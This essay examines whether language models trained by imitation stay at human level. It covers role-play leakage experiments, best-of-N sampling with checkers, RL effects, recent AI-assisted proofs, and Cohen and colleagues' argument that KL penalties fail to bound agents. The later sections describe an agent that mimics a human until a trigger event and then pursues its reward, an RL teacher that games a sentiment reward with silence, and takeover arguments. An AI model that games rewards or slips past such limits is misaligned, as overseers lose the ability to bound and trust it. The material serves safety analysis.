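### Unwillingness and inability

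Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which they argue discourages deceit more strongly than open aggression, so the models replace scheming with anger. In that case the models would be unwilling to write the cunning lines, meaning that training has made the lines unlikely but another prompt could bring them out. If the models were unable to write them, no prompt would work. As with the detective's wrong plaintext, we can't tell which it is from a single bad scene.

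Claude's version of the tower scene is hard to explain by reluctance alone. A model that avoided unpleasantness would presumably have toned down the threats and insults, but Claude wrote them. Its characters' worst mistakes were giving away secrets. Keeping a secret through a conversation takes skill in tracking what each person knows and wants, which a model may lack even if nothing in its training discourages deceit. However, glm-4.6 handled the scene better despite ranking below Claude for general conversation, which is some reason to think that Claude was not held back by a lack of general ability.

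Other results from the same benchmark fit the safety explanation only loosely. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the largest average deductions, as Yi and colleagues expected. But deductions were also large for loyalty, which safety training has no obvious reason to suppress. The average deduction was larger for loyal villains (3.74) than for manipulative ones (3.39), and about the same for loyal paragons (3.43) as for manipulative egoists (3.42). Three of the five villains that the models played best were manipulative.

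The ranking of models is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Yi and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.1, from a company known for its safety training, came 16th of 18 at playing villains. But the two models below it were qwen3-max and deepseek-v3, and the researchers did not measure how much safety training any model had received. Villains might also be harder to play for other reasons. They make up only 2.6% of the characters in the larger collection the test was drawn from, so models may have had fewer of them to learn from. A scheme may also take more planning to write than an act of kindness. Comparing the same model before and after its safety training would test the effect of that training directly.

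The actor instruction was meant to separate real limits in role-playing from refusals to play the part. It probably reduces outright refusals, but a model can accept the part and still play it tamely. Letting seven of the models reason before answering did not raise their average score for villains, which was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. Yi and colleagues did not report asking the models to revise a tame performance, the step that took Claude-3.5's weak student from 74% to 27%. A much craftier Maeve in a second draft would show that the model already had the skill when it wrote the first.

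A more thorough test would keep the problem the same and change only the morality. In one version, Maeve has to talk her way into the tower to seize power. In another, an undercover agent has to talk her way into the same tower to free a prisoner. In a third, the model plays no character, and the user asks what a visitor should say to get past this king. A separate copy of the model plays the king without knowing the plan, and researchers count how often he opens the door.

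If the agent gets in and Maeve does not, playing a villain is holding the model back. If only the advice works, the model can devise the approach but does not carry it out when it has to tell the lies itself, whether for good or bad reasons. Training that discourages all deception would produce this result. If all three fail, the more likely explanation is that the model lacks the ability, although a different prompt might still succeed.

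## Characters that know what only the model knows

If a model plays a weak pupil but passes the exam, the character is showing the model's own ability. A character can also reveal single facts that only the model knows, and these are easier to spot. If he repeats a secret that nobody told him, the knowledge must have come from outside the character.

Sometimes a character reveals a fact it shouldn't know because the fact is elsewhere in the prompt, as when a game gives the model a description of a whole scene, including things the character can't see. In other cases the model learned the fact in training, as when a medieval monk in a story explains antibiotics. A character who reveals a secret from the scene description knows no more than the person who wrote it. The monk may know more than the story's human author, if the rest of the story reads like the work of someone who knew no medicine.

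### Secrets in the scene description

Computer games and simulations often keep a record of what each character can hear, see and understand. They pass this record to a language model, which writes one character's lines. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the lines are consistent with the record. The title comes from psychology, where the "curse of knowledge" is the difficulty people have setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

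In one of the 480 scenes, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal community. The scene data include a remark by Alex, "The glove is in the church", marked as something Mira can't hear. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location. The model had her reply "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and add that he wasn't speaking to her directly. In a separate run, Zhang showed the model the same scene and asked it, out of character, whether Mira had heard the remark, and it answered no.

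A character could also name the right place by luck. To measure luck, Zhang gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and the model's Mira reported the broom and the stairwell. The measure of leaking, which Zhang calls net use, is

D = I(target) − I(foil)

Here I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene and 0 if not, and I(foil) is defined the same way for the object or place from the twin. A model that ignored the hidden fact and always had Mira suggest the church would score 1 in her scene and −1 in the twin, for an average of 0. A model that leaked the fact in every reply and never named the one from the twin would average 1, which Zhang reports as 100 percentage points.

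In 288 of the scenes, a character from a computer game is present while other people speak either a language the character doesn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or English that the character can't hear. Zhang ran these scenes on 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Net use averaged 66.7 points for the foreign speech and 72.2 for the unheard speech, and every model scored above 45 on both. Mira's scene comes from the other 192, which also covered hidden actions and private messages. In 96 of these scenes, net use was 60.6 points for hidden actions and 72.0 for private messages.

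Most of this leaking happened even though the models had correctly read what the character could understand. Ten of the 11 models correctly stated whether the character could understand the foreign speech in at least 87% of scenes, and in the scenes that models read correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. For example, one character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the parking lot. For unheard speech, however, two models often misread whether the character could hear it, so part of their leaking was a reading error. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When characters played by four of the models had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object to one of them raised the share who searched there by 49 to 63 points.

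Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. These runs used only the question that drew the most leaks, which asks directly what the others said. The open-weight average in the table is for the same question, so it is higher than the averages above.

| Model | Net use, unknown language | Net use, unheard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average of open-weight models | 82 | 87 |
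| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. They could all translate the foreign remarks, and their characters passed the content on in about 99% of replies when the scene allowed them to understand it. The models therefore had the knowledge and left it out only when the character lacked it. A character can know much less than the model, even when the answer is in the model's prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more than the others, but its leakage score for foreign speech fell from 26.0 to 3.0 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

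A model could pass one version of the test and fail another. Gemma-4-31B did not leak unheard speech when Zhang asked what was said in scenes with the same format as Mira's. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised its net use of that speech to 62 points, and raised it from 0 to 96 on a second set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 points when only the description of the character changed. Changing the layout, description, instructions and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

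Zhang then had the open-weight models write the character's line as the scene's author instead of in character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only 6 points below role-play in each case. When the models wrote as a narrator, who can know everything, they stated the hidden content almost every time. Zhang suggests that models have learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and mentions things the characters failed to notice. On this account, the model continues the scene as someone who sees all of it.

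That fits the view of the model as an author who writes a character, but is not strong evidence for it. A competent novelist sees the whole scene and would still keep Mira ignorant. The similar scores could mean that the models write as an author in both cases, or that they pay little attention to which role the prompt gives them. Zhang measured only what the models wrote, not how they produced it.

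Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points. Keeping the secret out of the prompt worked much better. When Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero. An instruction had also fallen short for the simulated fifth-graders.

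Mira's leak is a slip that a careless human author could also make, since the author would know where the glove is. The foreign-language scenes go slightly further. To report a Japanese remark in English, the model had to translate it, so a character with no claimed ability in Japanese showed the model's ability to read it. A novelist who knew no Japanese could not have made that slip when continuing the same scene. But translating a short sentence is well within human ability, and the scenes were short, with only one hidden fact each.

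### Facts learned in training

Software can remove a secret from the prompt, but not what a model learned in training. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to train characters to be ignorant instead. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model, and trained a separate copy for each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. Each copy learned from 1,400 to 2,200 scenes of the figure's life, which a chatbot wrote from a profile. Each copy also learned from fewer than 100 extra "protective" scenes, in which someone presses the character about things the character could not know and the character reacts with confusion.

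The researchers then asked Beethoven how to write quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, in the programming language Python. The Beethoven without protective scenes answered. The one with them said he didn't understand and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT's Beethoven, which relied only on a prompt, said he did not know this "Python", but then compared composing music to arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm.

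Shao and colleagues describe the aim as forgetting, but the Beethoven character trained with protective scenes had only learned to respond as if he didn't know Python. The experiment offers no evidence that the model had lost that knowledge. They also saw a possible benefit in letting characters use what the model knows, because great minds of the past could then draw on more knowledge than any human brain can hold.

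A character from a novel poses a harder problem, because the model may know the whole plot while the character is still in the middle of it. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) placed 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments in their stories, such as Harry Potter in his first year at school, and had models answer interview questions in their voices. The prompt included an instruction not to mention later events. On questions about future events, GPT-4o's answers were consistent with the character's point in the story only 46% of the time.

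Not all of these failures show knowledge from training. In one question, the interviewer asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school, which happens a year later. The question mentions the event, so a model that plays along may just be accepting what the interviewer says. But if the interviewer asks first-year Harry who his wife is and he names Ginny Weasley, the name must come from the model's knowledge of the books. The 46% covers both kinds of question.

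Ahn and colleagues then added a separate step in which the same model first worked out the book and chapter of the event in the question. If the event was in the character's future, the software added a hint telling the character not to answer. GPT-4o's score rose to 94.5%. GPT-4o could evidently place events in order well enough, but didn't do so reliably while speaking as Harry. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step had raised its score only from 46.5% to 48.5%.

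Historical fiction needs the same restraint about the real world. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models that were told to answer as if their knowledge ended on a given date. When a question asked directly about something that changed later, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, but it may say 2021 because its training data covers the pandemic. Two models with extra training in reasoning succeeded on such questions between 48% and 72% of the time.

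A character can also deny knowing something and still be influenced by it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had five models play survey respondents who knew little about the subject. Like Zhang, they gave each obscure real item an invented twin, in this case one with a similar-looking name. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". In 96 questions to each of two models, no respondent claimed to know the real item when the prompt stated that they had never heard of it. Yet across all five models, the respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points above their invented twins on a seven-point scale.

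This effect is small. Models playing experts who could use their knowledge rated items with good and bad records at least 2.8 points apart. Part of the gap may also arise because a real name sounds more trustworthy than an invented one, but that would not explain why respondents rated real household chemicals and food additives with a bad record 0.36 points below their twins. Lee and colleagues did not test people who really lacked the knowledge, and even an unfamiliar chemical name can sound dangerous.

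### Simulated weak students

Some teachers who practise on simulated pupils have noticed that the pupils know too much. In *TutorUp* (2025), two participants in a tutor-training study called the simulated students "too smart". *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem the competence paradox and proposes that developers specify exactly what a simulated learner knows. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. *StudentSim* (2026) describes the paradox as a conflict between the instruction to know less and the model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful.

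Models don't always follow instructions of this kind in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* examines 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, each with a profile of the pupil's knowledge and misconceptions. It includes only conversations in which the pupil departed from the profile at least once, so its figures don't show how often pupils do so overall. The pupil showed knowledge or methods beyond the profile in 36.5% of departures in a first-grade addition lesson, 66.9% in a third-grade subtraction lesson and 55.4% in a fifth-grade science lesson. In another 8% to 12% of departures, the pupil recognised a misconception or learned from the teacher when the profile ruled this out.

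The researchers then recreated some of the slips in which the pupil had shown too much ability. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat slipped again in 61.7% of attempts when given only the teacher's last question. When also given the conversation so far, it slipped in 70% to 90% of attempts, depending on how the researchers presented the conversation. They suggest that keeping a misconception competes with responding to the teacher. Other language models judged whether each reply was a slip, and their majority verdict matched a manual check on 81% of about 200 replies.

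More capable models generally slipped less often. This fits Zhang's results for proprietary models. Within one family of small open-weight models, however, Zhang found that net use rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. Greater ability seems to help a model keep to a character's limits, but it also gives the model more knowledge to leak. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more often in conversation with high reasoning effort than with none.

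A pupil who suddenly subtracts correctly has shown a skill as well as a fact, which is closer to reasoning than naming the church is. But any adult author could do the same subtraction, so the skill is beyond the pupil but not the author.

### When a leaked fact looks like good reasoning

Suppose a novel set in January 2023 includes a political analyst who correctly predicts the surprises of the next two years. Readers would credit her with unusual insight. If a model wrote the novel later, her predictions may come from accounts of those events in its training data. A human novelist could use hindsight in the same way.

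A forecasting experiment measured how much this kind of memory can look like skill. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events happened before any model's training data ended, and the others happened after all the models' data had ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

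Later events might also be harder to predict, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions about the last quarter of 2024. They measured error with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the 2024 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. Since DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better on those, its advantage on the 2024 questions most likely came from memory.

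In an audit, about 98% of the models' reasoning traces did not refer to anything after the cutoff, but the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge, so reading the traces would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining gaps, although they did better on the Tokyo Olympics question. This is probably because a model can work out from the four-year cycle what someone in 2018 would expect, but has no comparable way to work out exactly how confident a forecaster who didn't know the result would be about an election.

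Facts that leak from a model's training can give a character knowledge its author lacks. A novelist who had never programmed could not have written a Beethoven who produces a working quicksort. But programmers have published quicksort many times, so Beethoven would have gained only breadth, like the heroine of the village mystery. Having facts doesn't make a character good at using them. Shao and colleagues note that a model playing a mathematician may have opinions about mathematical research and still struggle with hard problems.

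Zhang's twin scenes could be adapted to test reasoning. A character who knows nothing about codes could overhear a message in a new cipher, and the twin scene would use the same cipher for a different message. If the character reveals the correct plaintext in both scenes, the model must have broken the cipher while playing someone who couldn't. Researchers could then make the ciphers harder and give the same scenes to human writers, with a fixed amount of time for each. The foreign-language scenes are an easy version of this test, with translation in place of codebreaking. If the character revealed the plaintext of a cipher that none of the writers could solve, that would show it had picked up the model's reasoning ability as well as its knowledge.

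## What follows for claims that imitation stops at human level

The claim that imitation stops at human level has several versions, because "human level" can mean the level of the writer the model is imitating, of the best single human in the training data, or of all human knowledge combined. If a character broke a cipher that none of the human writers could break, that would disprove one version but not all of them. Some people deny that there is any limit.

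### Four ceilings

| Ceiling | What the claim rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The writer the model is imitating | The model copies that writer closely, the software samples at the natural probabilities, and nobody changes the opening text | A detective who solves more ciphers than such writers do |
| The best single human in the data | Combining people's skills and cancelling out their slips gains nothing | A model that beats every person it learned from |
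| All human knowledge pooled | The model can combine what people wrote but cannot go beyond it | A solution that needs an idea nobody had recorded |
| None | Training keeps rewarding better prediction past human ability | A general proof of a limit; one model that stops improving shows only its own |

There is already evidence against both the writer's ceiling and the best-human ceiling. Chatbots playing fifth-graders far outscored real ones, and a small chess model outplayed the strongest of the weak players it had learned from once researchers lowered its sampling temperature. Language models passed the best-human ceiling in breadth of knowledge some time ago. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) treats their knowledge and short-term memory as a problem for scientists who want a model of an ordinary reader. The best-human ceiling is still plausible for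 a single deep problem, where all the experts may be stuck at the same point, with no scattered mistakes to cancel out.

The pooled ceiling is harder to test because it is vague. Every provable theorem follows from axioms printed in textbooks, so in one sense a model could prove any of them and stay within the pool. The ceiling rules something out only if "pooled knowledge" means the methods people have recorded, and experts can disagree about whether a proof uses a new method.

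An argument that imitation makes a model safe works only if the ceiling on the model's ability is below what the harm requires. Cohen and Hutter's argument about takeover stories relies on the writer's ceiling, but a designer can't rely on it while users can change which writer the model imitates by changing the opening text. To rule out takeover, the designer therefore has to show that the model stays within the pooled ceiling and that humans' pooled knowledge contains no working takeover plan. None of the three human ceilings is low enough to rule out harms that some people can already cause.

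### Who defends a ceiling and who denies it

Nadav Brandes's *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) proposed chaining together many outputs of a model like GPT-4 to build capable systems that reason in English and use external tools. Brandes thought this might reach roughly human level and would be safer than open-ended reinforcement learning. He accepted that language models could in theory pass human level, but expected prediction to push them there much more weakly than reinforcement learning would. He compared this to chess and Go, where a program that learns to predict human moves ends up weaker than one that learns to win. He wrote that language models will have abilities "anchored in human capabilities", because training gives a model no reason to learn a fact that nobody has known and that has no bearing on how people think.

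The doctors' notes on an unfamiliar disease are a counterexample, since a model that predicts them well has learned something the doctors did not know. Anchoring a model to human level also makes it less safe than the title suggests. In reply to a comment, Brandes agreed that a roughly human-level system would be very dangerous however well aligned it was, since a few of the world's eight billion people could use it for stupid or evil purposes.

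Later in 2023, *On the future of language models* argued similarly that plain language models scale to about human level because they emulate human outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper of practical lessons from reinforcement learning that makes no safety argument, puts the point more bluntly. It considers a model that must decide whether to search again when its first results are thin. More examples of good searching won't make the model better than whoever produced them: "Imitate them perfectly and you match them. You do not pass them." This is right at the natural sampling temperature, but the chess models show that it can fail at a lower one.

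The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion about where AI is going. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". Silver and Sutton agree with Brandes that learning from outcomes goes further than imitation, but they disagree about whether to use it.

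Others deny that it is safe to stop at imitation. Yudkowsky argues that predicting text is harder than writing it. David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible learner trained to copy human decisions should end up with something like the planning process that produced them. The argument does not establish how well such a learner would plan.

### What takes a real system beyond imitation

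Brandes warned against training models on tasks that reward long-term consequences. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of post-training, and its effect on an imitator has a simple form when they also penalise the model for moving away from its base. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training:

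π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(y | x) / β)

Here π₀ is the base model's probability for answer y to question x, R is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the weight of each correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right 1% of the time before training is then right 99.6% of the time, and one that was right once in 22,000 attempts is right about half the time. An answer that had zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after training.

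So reinforcement learning of this kind amplifies what the imitator already does occasionally. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that this describes most of what reinforcement learning has done so far. He cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models, given up to about a thousand tries, could generally solve the problems that their reinforcement-trained versions solved. In his invented example, reinforcement learning raises a task's success rate from 0.1% to 90%, which is about 10 doublings, whereas getting from random text to 0.1% takes hundreds of doublings. He therefore expects models to be strongest where there are both human ideas to learn from and answers that software can check.

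Byrnes notes that this evidence comes from old, openly available models, and that a paper by Liu and colleagues reports the opposite: reinforcement-trained models solved some problems that the base models never solved. Byrnes suspects this is because the problems were long. If a solution takes 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, so an experiment would almost certainly record no successes. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Byrnes calls this an improvement in reliability, with no new kind of step, but for a user the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before.

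Commenters objected that Byrnes's measure treats all information alike. They argued that a small change in when a model backtracks or questions an assumption could matter far more than many facts about pastries. Byrnes replied by contrasting language models with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours. He thinks nothing comparable has happened inside a language model.

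Long reasoning before answering is a second departure from imitation, because it gives the model time to draft, which it lacks when it imitates finished pages. Each line may look like something a person would write, but the full reasoning can be far longer than any person's.

Tools take the system further from its sources because they return information that no writer supplied. For example, a model playing a detective could run code to try every key of a simple cipher and find the correct plaintext. In Brandes's safe path, the model still learned by imitation, but it already had tools and long chains of reasoning, machinery that no imitated writer had.

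### A hundred attempts and a checker

Choosing among many attempts requires no further training. As with the puzzle that one attempt in a thousand solves, enough tries make a rare success likely. If the imitated writer succeeds 1% of the time and a checker can recognise a working solution, the chance of finding one in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The model has not become any better than the writer, but the system of model and checker usually succeeds where the writer usually fails.

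The result depends heavily on the checker. If it accepts 1% of bad solutions, about half of the solutions it accepts are bad, because bad ones are 99 times as common as good ones. If it accepts 10% of bad solutions, only about 9% of the accepted solutions work. The calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that always solves one problem out of 100 and never solves the rest also averages 1%, but a hundred attempts at each problem would still solve only one.

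A checker that recognises progress along the way greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. In the problem with 20 steps and a 10% chance at each, suppose the checker can tell whether each step is the right one. The model can then make 50 attempts at the first step, keep one that passes, and go on to the second. With 1,000 attempts at single steps, it has about a 90% chance of getting through all 20. Without the intermediate checks, the same model would need on the order of 10²⁰ complete attempts. Real checkers fall between these cases. For example, software can confirm that a line of a proof is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof.

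A hundred human writers with the same checker would also succeed 63% of the time. Selection on its own therefore has the same effect as adding more workers. It can let a system outperform every human who has worked on a problem, if few people have worked on it or they gave up early.

### Research-level mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that several independent programs accept the proof, and that the theorem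 it proves is identical to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

This is one of hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Another is the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced about a million lines of Lean, and that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November. They said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

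Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a less secure result that month. In a 79-page paper, they claim that under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on when Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. For the Riemann proof, the remaining hurdles are institutional. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

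On checkable problems of this kind, systems built around language models have gone further than any individual human who tried. Claude had help from Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks and produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person almost three years to read at two minutes a page, eight hours a day.

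It is much less clear whether the systems have passed the pooled ceiling. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, uses many ideas people had toyed with but not put together. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

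The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was held up by a shortage of expert labour, which a model with a checker supplies. Witten guesses that a solution to the second part of the problem, for which he thinks no such groundwork exists, is still far off.

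These results are poor evidence about whether pure imitation stops at human level. The systems also had post-training, a proof checker and room for enormous numbers of failed attempts, and nobody can yet say how much each contributed. The results do show that even if imitation alone stops at human level, the systems people use don't have to.

They also came from a mathematician working with an assistant, which leaves open whether Claude would have found the same steps while playing a mathematician in a novel. The persona experiments described earlier do not settle this, because they used exam questions and judgements of quality, and expert roles changed the exam scores little. Researchers could test it directly by choosing theorems that a model proves in Lean 1% of the time when asked plainly, then asking it to write chapters in which the heroine proves the same theorems in Lean. Lean would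 check both sets of proofs, so no one would have to judge whether she sounds clever. Researchers would need about 4,700 attempts under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not a reliable limit

Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that a KL penalty can't be relied on to keep a system roughly human as reinforcement learning adds skill, when the base model only predicts what humans would do.

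One problem is that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a person, without the agent being close to the person. If a person would never take a certain action, an imitator that cannot rule this action out gives it a tiny probability. A trained agent that takes the action just as rarely matches the imitator here, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it can take an action the person never takes.

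Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Among these programs is one that behaves exactly like the human until some event E happens, and from then on does whatever earns a high reward. As long as E has not happened, this program predicts the human perfectly well, so no amount of data counts against it. The imitator has to keep some weight on it, and the agent can exploit that weight once E occurs. The KL cost, in bits, is at most about

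d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward, E is the event, and d is a small constant. The last term covers the reward level v that the agent aims for, multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. A simple reward and a simple event make the cost small. If the total came to 50 bits, an agent could pay it once and then pursue its reward for the rest of its life.

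Collecting more data barely helps, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem assumes that the base model approximates this ideal imitator, which no computer can run exactly, and that the new event can be described briefly. It also assumes that the designers chose a reward that differs from what they want, so that a nearly perfect score is bad. The agent must be clever enough to find the high-scoring behaviour, and its KL budget must be large enough to allow it.

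Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which Mixtral also wrote. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of KL divergence based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's empty replies kept earning the neutral reward. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

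With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can routinely do something the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than its budget suggested. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total budget did not make silence rarer, and at 20 nats silence became more common. A penalty that looks strict when averaged per word can therefore permit a large change.

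Silence takes no skill, so the experiment shows that inhuman behaviour can get past the penalty, but not that superhuman ability can. The researchers also say that their base model and training were too weak to test the theorem. But a similar calculation applies to skill. Raising a solution's probability from the base model's 1% to 100% uses ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is well within the smaller budget.

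The paper proposes a different base model, built on the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the human assigns, and asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree. With high probability, it never rates an action as more likely than the human does, so a system that stays close to it also stays close to the human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Even with this base model, the paper predicts "decently-superhuman performance", so the proposal would limit catastrophic behaviour without holding ability to human level.

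### What a designer would have to show

A designer who relies on a human-level ceiling would first have to show whose abilities the training data record. Text from chess engines, proof software or stronger models would raise the ceiling above human level. *What Broke & Why* counts a stronger model as an ordinary source of demonstrations. Byrnes similarly considers a company that trains a model to imitate reasoning another company's model learned through reinforcement. He counts the result as reinforcement learning, although the method is imitation. A designer could restrict the data. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites evidence that models learn a good deal about language from human-scale amounts of text, and expects such limits to curb both knowledge and short-term memory. It also warns that a model may generalise differently from people even with the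 right data.

Sampling is harder to control than data. The designer would have to state the temperature, how many attempts a user can make and what the user could check them with, and then measure success over at least that many attempts. Even if a model fails 1,000 times out of 1,000, its true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that a user's chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts is below 1%, testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot limit users' attempts.

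A small KL divergence from a predictive base model would not be enough to show that later training kept the system at human level. The designer would need to show that no stage of training rewarded outcomes, or else give up the argument from imitation and measure the finished system's abilities directly. The designer would also need to account for reasoning length and tools, because a base model tested on short answers may do much better with thousands of pages of working and a program that checks them.

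Finally, the human-level ceiling has to hold in every role a user can give the system. Unimpressive answers from the assistant, and an exam score that doesn't rise when it plays "a world-class physicist", are not enough to show this. The tests would also have to include long tasks and prompts that make a correct answer likely, such as the opening of a published solution that experts have already confirmed. Because each extra role gives the user another set of attempts, the tests would have to measure how often a determined user succeeds by trying many roles and keeping any answer that passes the check.
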